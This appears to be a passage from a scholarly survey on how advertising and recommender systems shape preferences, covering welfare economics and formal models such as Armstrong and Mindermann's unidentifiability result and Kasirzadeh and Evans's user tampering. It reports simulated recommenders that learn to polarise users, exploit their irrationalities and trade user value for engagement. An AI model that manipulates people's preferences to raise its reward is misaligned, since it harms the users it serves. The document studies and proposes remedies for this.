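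They admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and defend it as the assumption that has explained the most. But the thesis doesn't settle whether the shoe buyer gained, because in their model an advert can raise demand whether the buyer's new belief is true or false. He gains 3 units if the shoes do bring him 9 units of prestige, but loses 2 if the advert fooled him and they bring only 4.

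*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) also keeps tastes fixed, but treats the advert itself as something people consume alongside the product. In an interview for Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares adverts and products to films and popcorn, each of which makes people want the other. An advert is a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if they would have to be paid to see it. Either kind can raise sales, just as divorce can make people drink more without making them happier. Becker and Murphy think that television and radio adverts tend to lower their audiences' utility, often by making people anxious or envious, and that the programmes compensate audiences for the adverts.

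The shoe buyer's figures fit either an advert that makes the shoes more glamorous or one that makes him miserable about not owning them.

| Situation | His utility without the shoes | His utility with the shoes, before paying | Most he would pay | Where he ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advert | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 (he doesn't buy at 6) |
| Glamorous advert | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Advert that provokes envy | −5 | 4 | 9 | −2 |

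After seeing the envious advert, he is right to buy, because −2 is better than −5, but he would have been better off never seeing it. The seller's records are identical for the two adverts, so a system that learned from sales would learn to produce both. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, observes that adverts that make people discontented with what they own can be as effective as those that improve the product, and concludes from Becker and Murphy's test that most advertising is a bad. So even if tastes never change, a purchase after an advert is poor evidence that the advert benefited the buyer.

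### Institutions that form preferences

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, rejects the assumption that tastes are fixed. He argues that markets and other economic institutions influence preferences by changing how people interpret a choice, whether they act for rewards or for the activity's own sake, which social norms survive, what people learn from the tasks they do, and how they raise and teach children. He defines a preference as any lasting reason for behaviour, including values and habits. A change counts as a new preference only if it carries over to other settings, so the honesty of Ricard's merchant is a new preference only if he is also honest outside trade.

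Bowles cites an experiment by Breer and Locke (1965), who gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The tasks changed participants' views on apparently unrelated subjects, including abstract values about the individual and society. He also cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's example of a factory worker who becomes a foreman and soon takes on other foremen's opinions, because his old ones clash with giving orders all day. Bowles thinks people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent, without choosing them. He also thinks such influences, where researchers have studied them, are at least as powerful as advertising.

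He concedes that the evidence for most of the five effects would not convince a determined sceptic. According to Bisin and Verdier (2023), economists have worked intensively over the past two decades to model how preferences form. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that payments meant to encourage generous behaviour commonly interact with people's altruism and sense of duty, sometimes weakening them.

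If Bowles is right, economists cannot evaluate an institution simply by asking how well it satisfies preferences, because the answer depends on which preferences they use. Suppose a firm introduces individual bonuses, and its staff come to care more about money and less about helping each other. The firm has become a worse place to work by their old preferences, but it may have become a better one by their new preferences.

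### Judging by the tastes before and after

An economist could avoid choosing between people's tastes before and after advertising by looking for conclusions that hold under both. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) found that firms do too much taste-changing advertising in a wide range of plausible circumstances, even when they judged the outcome by people's tastes after the adverts and counted the firms' profits as a benefit.

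An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm makes shoes for 2 a pair and sells 100 pairs at 6, for a profit of 400. A campaign that costs 60 would let it sell 105 pairs at 6.50, for a profit of 412.50, so it advertises. Judged by people's tastes after the campaign, the 100 pairs they would have bought anyway are worth the same in both outcomes. The five extra pairs are worth about 6.50 each and cost 2 to make, a gain of about 22.50, which is less than the 60 spent on the campaign. The firm still profits because it collects another 0.50 on each of the first 100 pairs, but its customers lose that same 50.

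Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer, because an advert can also change who buys. Suppose a shop has one pair of shoes left. Ann values them at 7 and Ben at 4, so Ann would buy them. If an advert raises Ben's valuation to 9 and leaves Ann's unchanged, Ben outbids her. Selling to Ben instead of Ann is a gain of 2 by their tastes after the advert, which Dixit and Norman's analysis leaves out, but a loss of 3 by their tastes before it. The two standards disagree again, so somebody has to decide which valuation has authority.

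### Testing how a preference formed

Philosophers and economists have tried to decide whether a shaped preference still has authority by asking how it formed, whether the person endorses it when informed, and whether it serves her interests.

Colburn's account of covert influence is a test of how a preference formed. He borrows a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. Each person thinks she wants it because it is delicious, but the frames explain her sudden desire, and they could not explain it if she knew that they did. Crisp argues that ordinary adverts can work the same way. A cosmetics brand may sell because its adverts tie it to an unconscious wish for adventure, and a slogan that spelled out the connection would only make people laugh.

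A researcher could apply this test to the viewer's home screen. She may choose a crime drama because it is at the top, but believe she chose it on its merits. To check for this, the researcher could explain the ordering to half of a group of viewers and see whether their choices change. However, a person can know exactly how an app holds her attention and still use it all night. Colburn argues only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be independent, and leaves open whether that is enough.

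The main difficulty is that a preference can have a bad origin and still deserve respect. Suppose a manipulative advert persuades a man to take his first harp lesson, and he then plays with delight for thirty years. It would be odd to discount his love of the harp because a music school once tricked him. Colburn can reply that the advert no longer explains the preference, since the man now has reasons of his own. But this reply relies on the man's endorsement, so a bad origin is better treated as a reason to ask him again whether he endorses the preference than as a conclusive reason to discount it.

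### Testing for informed endorsement

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained endorsement by distinguishing preferences about things, such as a desire for cigarettes, from preferences about those preferences, such as a wish not to want cigarettes. For Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's ordinary preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of these higher-order ones. Commercial influence would then be harmless if a person who knew about it still approved of what she had come to want.

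Marilyn Friedman's objection, which Colburn discusses, is that something may have shaped the approval too. She describes a woman brought up to obey her husband who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account, her autonomy seems to require her to suppress her reluctance, although most readers will think it is more authentic than her wish to be obedient. Asking whether she endorses that wish only moves the problem up a level, because the same upbringing may have produced the endorsement. The problem can recur at every higher level, and anyone who stops at a particular level has to explain why it is exempt.

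Dworkin's remedy requires reflection itself to be free of influences that subvert it, such as hypnosis. He admits he has no general account of which influences do this, and the requirement brings back the question of how a preference formed.

The regress shows that endorsement cannot establish authority by itself, but not that all endorsements are equally weak. A woman's parents, friends and schools also shaped the judgment she uses to assess a pair of shoes, but unlike the shoe company, they earn nothing if she approves of the shoes. Her approval after a month away from the company's advertising, as in the repaired version of Marcuse's account, is therefore better evidence than a satisfaction survey the company sends during a campaign. Her later approval still has causes, but they no longer include recent pressure from the company.

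### Testing against a person's interests

Sen's and Nussbaum's cases suggest that one can avoid the regress by asking whether a preference is good for the person who has it. A widow needs food and medicine whether or not she approves of her situation. This test works best for basic needs, which people share and outsiders can often observe. It is less useful for most of what commercial systems sell, since there is no agreed standard for judging whether a crime drama or a documentary is better for a viewer.

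It also lets someone else decide whether a person's preference has authority. Khader's bargaining woman may understand her interests better than the aid worker who assesses them. People can also have good reasons to act against their own interests, as a daughter does when she gives up a career to nurse her father.

The economist Robert Sugden objects to correcting people's preferences, whether to serve their interests or to match what they would want if they made no mistakes. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone mind, and try to work out what that agent wants and help her get it. Sugden and his colleagues see no psychological evidence that this agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake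 or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. She may know everything relevant about both and make no mistake in her reasoning. Correcting for errors would then leave her choice just as dependent on the counter, and there would be no true preference for an economist to recover.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes that economists value opportunity instead. People have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants change and don't fit together. By this standard, the shop served the buyer well because it offered him the shoes at 6 and let him refuse, whichever valuation was the real one.

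Sugden's criticism also applies to the usual model of noisy choice in machine learning, which likewise assumes a stable utility beneath people's errors. His alternative is less convincing when a seller influences what people want. The buyer who saw the envious advert had every opportunity he had before, and he still ended up 2 worse off. Sugden can answer that the buyer would resent a regulator who overruled him. That may be true, but the buyer might also resent the advert.

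### Discarding suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a more limited correction. By their definition, a person *unambiguously* chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the circumstances. They count only such choices as evidence that *x* is better for her. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim explains that this approach defines welfare directly by choice, so economists need not make unverifiable assumptions about what people really want.

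Because it is so cautious, the standard often cannot settle which option is better. The buyer kept his 6 before the advert and gave it up for the shoes afterwards. He has chosen each option over the other, so neither is unambiguously better for him.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard some choices as suspect. The economist must rely on evidence about how the person made the choice, for example that the person did not notice, remember or understand available information, and not on a view of what the person ought to want. The remaining choices may then be consistent with each other.

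Whether the economist can discard one of the shoe buyer's choices depends on what the advert did. If it distracted him from small print saying that the shoes were for indoor use, she can discard the purchase, and his earlier refusal stands. If he had refused because he misread the price as 60, and the advert made him look again, she can discard the refusal. But if the advert made the shoes attractive to him, and he understood everything about them both times, she has no grounds to discard either choice. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can handle a buyer's mistake, but it gives no ranking when his tastes have changed.

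## Formal models of inferring preferences from behaviour

In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, an economist can discard a suspect choice because she has separate evidence about how the person made it. A system that learns from logs often has only the choices, so it is unclear how much it could learn about the person's preferences, even if they never change.

### One evening, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of her reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies what she does in each situation. It contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains her behaviour if *p(R)* = π.

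"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer. The observer still can't work out what she wants, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into her policy. In the same way, if two numbers add up to ten, either one could be any number.

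Suppose a viewer can play a crime drama or a documentary at nine o'clock, and she always plays the crime drama. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| Reading | Reward from crime drama | Reward from documentary | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward |
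| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Plays the crime drama whatever the rewards are |

A system that accepted the rational reading would show crime drama first again. If it accepted the anti-rational reading, it would hide crime drama from her, and under the indifferent reading it wouldn't matter what the system showed her. Comparisons also can't detect whether ten points have been added to every reward, but that is harmless because it leaves her ranking unchanged, whereas these three readings imply different rankings.

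Opposite preferences can also produce the same ordinary behaviour. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers.

They apply the same reasoning to manipulative adverts. If a man buys a product only after seeing such an advert, he may be a rational buyer who wants the product whenever he has seen the advert, or he may never have wanted it and the advert overrode his judgment. Both accounts predict every purchase he makes.

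### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Any pair that explains a policy also produces it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
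2. A few lines of code turn the policy into each of the three readings. For the rational one, the code gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and then picks the highest reward.
3. The three readings are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Suppose someone did find the correct account of the viewer, including all her biases. Reversing every reward and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones would make the program only slightly longer. The altered program would predict the same behaviour but attribute the opposite preferences to her.

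These results require a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right account is longer than the three readings, because it would have to settle many details that behaviour leaves open, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. Even if the shortest description of a person's behaviour does include her goals and biases, the right account would only tie for shortest with the three readings and its own reversal, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

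### Assumptions that narrow the field

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*.

An observer can exclude the anti-rational reading by assuming that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random. The observer can exclude the indifferent reading by assuming that choices depend on wants, so that the viewer would have been more likely to play the documentary if she had wanted it more. Neither assumption excludes the rational reading, on which she wanted all four episodes. To allow that she made a mistake, the observer needs a further assumption, such as that her regret the next morning is evidence against her choice the night before.

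*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that any method using behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. The usual model of noisy choice is one such assumption. It allows for occasional mistakes, but if someone makes the same mistake every night, it treats that as a strong preference.

How much an observer can learn about a user's preferences depends heavily on what it assumes about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which genre suits her best by guessing whatever she chose last. It can't learn how much she likes the others, because a viewer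 who finds documentaries almost as good and a viewer who hates them may both end up watching thrillers. If it assumes instead that she settles into noisy choice, it can use how often she picks other genres to infer how much she likes them relative to thrillers. With β = 1, a viewer who ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and documentaries 27% of the time values thrillers one point more than documentaries.

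Some biases cannot be detected from a record of choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users who learn from experience but misperceive part of it. Suppose a viewer enjoys half the crime dramas she tries but remembers 40% of the disappointing ones as good. She will believe that she enjoys 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of them. If the same distortion affects every genre, she will choose exactly like an unbiased viewer whose true rates of enjoyment match her inflated estimates, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from their choices, however many are recorded.

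An observer that intervenes can sometimes learn more than one that only watches. A person with confirmation bias discounts disappointments more heavily the surer she is that she likes something. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of deliberate disappointments can expose this bias in a viewer who is already confident she likes a genre, because she would keep watching it after an unbiased viewer had given up. To run this test, a streaming service would have to recommend things it expects people to dislike, and the test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the person already believes.

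A more specific theory of error can reveal a ranking that behaviour seems to contradict. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person who deliberates with probability α and then picks the option she ranks highest. Otherwise she picks on impulse, with odds that depend on how attractive each option is. Suppose the viewer ranks the documentary higher but deliberates only 20% of the time, and on impulse she is three times as likely to pick the crime drama. She will play the documentary with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Under the usual model of noisy choice, this would imply that she prefers crime drama. The dual-system model makes it possible to infer her deliberate ranking from her choices across different sets of options, but only because it already specifies how she errs.

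### A user with an impulsive and a deliberate system

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a similar division to study what happens when a platform maximises engagement. Their platform wants only to make its users better off. It maximises the length of their sessions because it can observe session length and can't observe value. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

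- *v̄* is the average value of an item to her deliberate system, for as long as that system wants more.
- *W* is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her deliberate system still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive system, which then carries her on to the next item before she can decide whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

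A session has two parts. Her deliberate system wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v̄* − *W* from each. After that she gets nothing from the items, but she stays for as long as her impulsive system keeps responding, which is another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, at a cost of *W* each. This gives

value = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

She foresees all this, so she stays away if the value of a visit would be negative. Suppose *v̄* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so that she wants five items and gains 10 from them. The platform then tries feeds that differ only in how moreish they are.

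| Moreishness *p* | Items after she has had enough | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | She stays away | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed that holds her attention longest is worth nothing to her, because the platform can keep lengthening her sessions until a visit is barely worthwhile. If it goes slightly further, she suddenly quits. The platform can't tell from session lengths that she is close to quitting. If a feed had no moreishness but kept her deliberate system interested for 14 items, her average session would be the same as with the feed in the third row, but the feed would be worth 28 to her instead of 1.

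### When engagement tracks value

Engagement is a good guide to value in this model when a platform improves its content without making it more moreish. If *p* stays at zero while *v̄* and *q* rise, sessions become both longer and more valuable. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement gives users nearly as much value as possible when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item.

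Moreish content can also be better. Suppose the value of an item in the example rises with moreishness, so that *v̄* = 3 + 0.8*p*. Moving from *p* = 0 to *p* = 0.5 lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and raises the session's value from 10 to 11. By *p* = 0.9 the session lasts 14 items, but its value has fallen to 4.6. A platform that ran an experiment at the lower end of this range would find that engagement and value rise together, but would be wrong to assume that they always do.

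Engagement can be misleading even when the user has no impulsive system. A short set of instructional videos might be worth 5 per item and satisfy her after two, for a total gain of 8 when *W* = 1. A padded series worth 1.5 per item might take ten videos to satisfy her, so she would watch five times as much for a gain of only 5.

To look for signs of the problem, a platform could survey users after their sessions and check whether longer sessions are worth more to them. In the model, value eventually falls as sessions get longer if the impulsive system is more persistent than the deliberate one (*p* > *q*), and eventually rises if *q* > *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest counting visitors, since longer sessions among fewer people may point to moreish content. Suggesting breaks is another test, because people who still want more will carry on afterwards, while those who are merely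 hooked get a chance to leave. Autoplay, which started three of the viewer's four episodes, has the opposite effect to a break and raises *p*.

The model counts only the deliberate system's gains as value, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This assumption is natural for a viewer who regrets her evening, but less so for one who enjoys crime drama and only likes people to think she loves documentaries. The model also leaves out habits and changing tastes, so it can't show how months of moreish content would affect a viewer.

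### Users who steer the algorithm

If users know that an algorithm is learning from them, they may act in ways meant to teach it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate system decides whether to engage with an item, and whose impulsive system then decides for how long. The algorithm uses her decisions to infer what type of user she is. Users commit to a strategy, and the algorithm, which has enough data to know these strategies, responds in the way that maximises total engagement.

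Suppose a documentary is worth 5 to the viewer and keeps her watching for 40 minutes, while a crime drama is worth 4 and keeps her watching for 60. If she accepts both, the algorithm will keep offering crime drama. To make crime drama less profitable than documentaries, she has to accept it less than two-thirds of the time, and she misses an episode she would have enjoyed each time she refuses.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali measures foresight by an *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future recommendations that she takes into account. When users with other tastes dominate the algorithm's expectations, she will steer it only if

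effective horizon > *r(b)* / (*r(b)* − *r(a)*),

where *r(b)* is her reward from the item she values more and *r(a)* is her reward from the tempting one. For the viewer this is 5/(5 − 4) = 5 recommendations. If crime drama were worth only 1 to her, the threshold would be 1.25. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she wants. A viewer who looks less far ahead accepts every crime drama, and the algorithm gets its way. If enough users share her tastes, this threshold doesn't apply.

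A small effort can substitute for some of the patience. Shirali adds a button that lets the user show disinterest with a small effort, such as an extra click. If pressing it lowers the viewer's utility by 0.1, her threshold falls from 5 recommendations to about 2.4. She no longer has to refuse every crime drama. She can accept almost two-thirds of them and press the button each time one appears, because the algorithm can now infer from the presses what type of user she is.

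Steering of this kind makes behaviour harder to interpret. The viewer refuses a crime drama she would have enjoyed, so an observer who took each refusal as a sign of dislike would be wrong. Shirali's algorithm avoids this error only because it has access to her strategy, and the model also assumes that she knows her own rewards. The groups in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* also send misleading signals, but they do it by inflating their ratings, whereas Shirali's user has to withhold engagement.

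### Knowing someone's irrationalities

One response to these difficulties is to have the system learn a person's biases as well as her choices, and correct for them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that this knowledge also gives the system power over her. A system that knows only her values has to offer her something she values to achieve its goal, while one that knows only her irrationalities can exploit them and give her nothing in return.

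They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The user finishes a video with probability exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²), where Δ*R* and Δ*p* are the video's distances from her preferences and her irrationalities, so she is more likely to finish a video that closely matches both. Her reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ*R*², which depends only on her preferences. She would get a reward of zero from doing something else.

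Suppose a recommender is choosing between two videos for a user. The first has Δ*R*² = 0.05 and Δ*p*² = 0.60, which gives her a 52% chance of finishing it and a reward of 5. The second has Δ*R*² = 0.15 and Δ*p*² = 0.10, which gives her a 78% chance of finishing it and a reward of −5. The recommender picks the second, which she is more likely to finish but which has the lower reward.

In simulations of 150 users, those whose recommender had information about both their preferences and their irrationalities finished about 77% of its videos on average and received an average reward of about −2.4. With a recommender that always chose the video closest to their preferences, users finished only about 46%, but their average reward was about +3. Users fared better at first with a recommender that started with information about their preferences alone, then worse as it learned their irrationalities.

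The size of the harm depends on figures that Gorman and Armstrong chose, including the point at which a video stops being worth watching. The recommender's goal matters as much as its knowledge, since a system that aimed to satisfy preferences would have no reason to pick the second video. They reply that developers have to refine a system's goal by trial and error, and that the system may learn how to influence people before its goal is right. They recommend that systems learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. But this requires a source other than behaviour, and anyone who does use behaviour needs an account of people's mistakes, which would also help a company exploit them.

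Some danger would remain even if an AI had the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI maximising an irrational person's true reward would gain by taking decisions away from her. If the viewer's deliberate system wants one episode and then bed, the AI might switch off the television after the first episode.

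## Formal models of learning from people whom the system can change

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot work out what a viewer wants, but it doesn't change what she wants, whereas a streaming service might. Suppose a month of crime drama makes her like crime drama more, and the service has plenty of it. A recommender that maximises her engagement over a year can raise its score by finding titles she already likes or by showing her titles that will make her easier to please later. The second method gives it an influence incentive.

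Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). They report his worry that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning may learn to pick items partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so change her interests and beliefs. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training reinforces whatever recommendations led to more clicks, whether they fit the user's existing interests better or changed those interests.

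### Two routes to a click

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe recommendation as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a series of choices. At each step, the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. For a recommender, the state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks, the action is the next item, and the reward is usually a count of clicks or likes. A discount factor sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones.

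Such a record leaves out why people click. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's interests. It affects her clicks, and recommendations can affect it in turn, so the system can earn reward by two routes:

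- recommendation → recorded click → reward
- recommendation → changed interests → later click → later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system gains reward by changing the user's interests instead of by the direct route its designers want. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect those interests and doing so would increase its expected reward. A trained system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later interests. The definition doesn't require harm, so a recommender that learned to introduce viewers to opera because opera lovers watch more would be tampering with them even if they were glad of it.

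Researchers had already proposed remedies for a related problem, *reward tampering*, in which a system alters the rule that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies don't work for recommenders that change their users. Such a recommender changes how often a user clicks but not the scoring rule, since each click still earns one point. Several of the remedies also work only if the system's records contain no information about the user's hidden interests, but a recommender needs that information to learn what to recommend.

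One remedy that might carry over is for a company to model a user's preferences in advance, then reward the recommender for the engagement the model predicts rather than her actual engagement. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep treating her as uninterested.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

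To find out whether ordinary training leads to tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The user's probability of clicking depends on the source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the others. When the recommender shows a partisan user an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

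Some invented figures show how the rule creates an incentive to influence the user. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by five percentage points. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. With only five recommendations left, however, influencing the user would no longer increase the expected number of clicks. One right-wing article followed by four left-wing ones would get 0.10 + 4 × 0.45 = 1.9 clicks, slightly fewer than the 2 expected from five left-wing articles.

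Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that provably converges on the best policy. With a left-wing user, the trained system recommended centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, the kind of articles he already liked. It also used these strategies with partisan users who had not been part of its training.

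Tampering gained the system very little. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Yet training settled on the polarising policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it, so even a small incentive to influence users can affect what a system learns. The simulation can't show how often real recommenders face such an incentive, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for how the simulated users changed.

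### Predicting and penalising a shift

A company that wants to avoid changing its users in unwanted ways has to predict how a new recommender would change them and decide which changes are unwanted. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method for both in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Carroll and colleagues predict preference changes by training a model on logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences and uses them to predict what she will choose from the next screen. It then adds that simulated choice to her history and repeats. If the screens come from a new recommender, the simulation forecasts how her preferences would change under it. The method depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues use the usual model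 of noisy choice, so they can mistake an error that a user makes regularly for a preference.

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference shifts that they consider safe and treat anything far from these as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One safe baseline is for the user to keep her initial preferences. The other is her *natural preference shift*, meaning the way her preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random. Ideally, they would compare her with someone who could consider everything on offer. Random selection is a substitute that at least removes the recommender's control. But a random feed still reflects the catalogue. If 70% of a service's titles are crime dramas, the viewer's "natural" preferences will form while most of what she is shown is crime drama.

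The penalty works by scoring each item a user chooses in three ways and adding up the results:

score = value to her as she is now + value by her initial preferences + value by her natural preferences.

If a recommender turns someone who loves documentaries into someone who loves crime drama, it will score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all users near 130°. The users adjusted their tastes towards what they expected the recommender to show them, following a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and others. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by shifting other users' tastes towards those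 directions. After training on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, the model predicted preferences almost as well as a method given the simulation's true rules.

They then compared recommenders that maximise reward at the next step with ones that maximise it over the whole interaction, with and without the penalty.

| | Next step, no penalty | Long term, no penalty | Next step, with penalty | Long term, with penalty |
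|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Reported total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value by their initial preferences and negative value by their natural ones. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight. A company that sells advertising would probably disagree, especially since even the simplest recommender got 5.71.

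The higher total is weak evidence for the penalty, since the penalised system trained on the same three terms that make up the total. The penalty still worked when the system trained entirely on the learned model of users, which is more informative. That system's total, measured by the true rules, was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one trained the same way without the penalty. A company might therefore be able to train a safer recommender without experimenting on its customers, if its model of them is good. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the system would gain by influencing users, and that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

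The penalty would have a problem even with a perfect model of users. If a viewer discovers opera through a recommender, her preferences move away from both baselines, and the penalty counts this against the recommender just as it would a habit she despised. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. Distinguishing the two cases requires deciding whose evaluation of the change should count.

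### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general form. They extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change and the system can influence it. They call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* and write it as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

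- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. Each one, written θ, covers everything about her that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from world state *s* and cognitive state θ to world state *s′* and cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the person.
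- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to the system's taking action *a* in state *s* and bringing about *s′*.

This model has a reward function for each cognitive state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has only one. Each function can evaluate what happens while the person is in a different state. At noon, for example, the viewer can judge what the service does when she is tired at midnight.

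A change in θ need not be a preference shift, since hunger or a new belief would also change θ if it affected a person's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer from her in her current state, because they doubt that any method can fully separate her preferences from her moods, beliefs and biases.

A policy π is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises

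E_π [ Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

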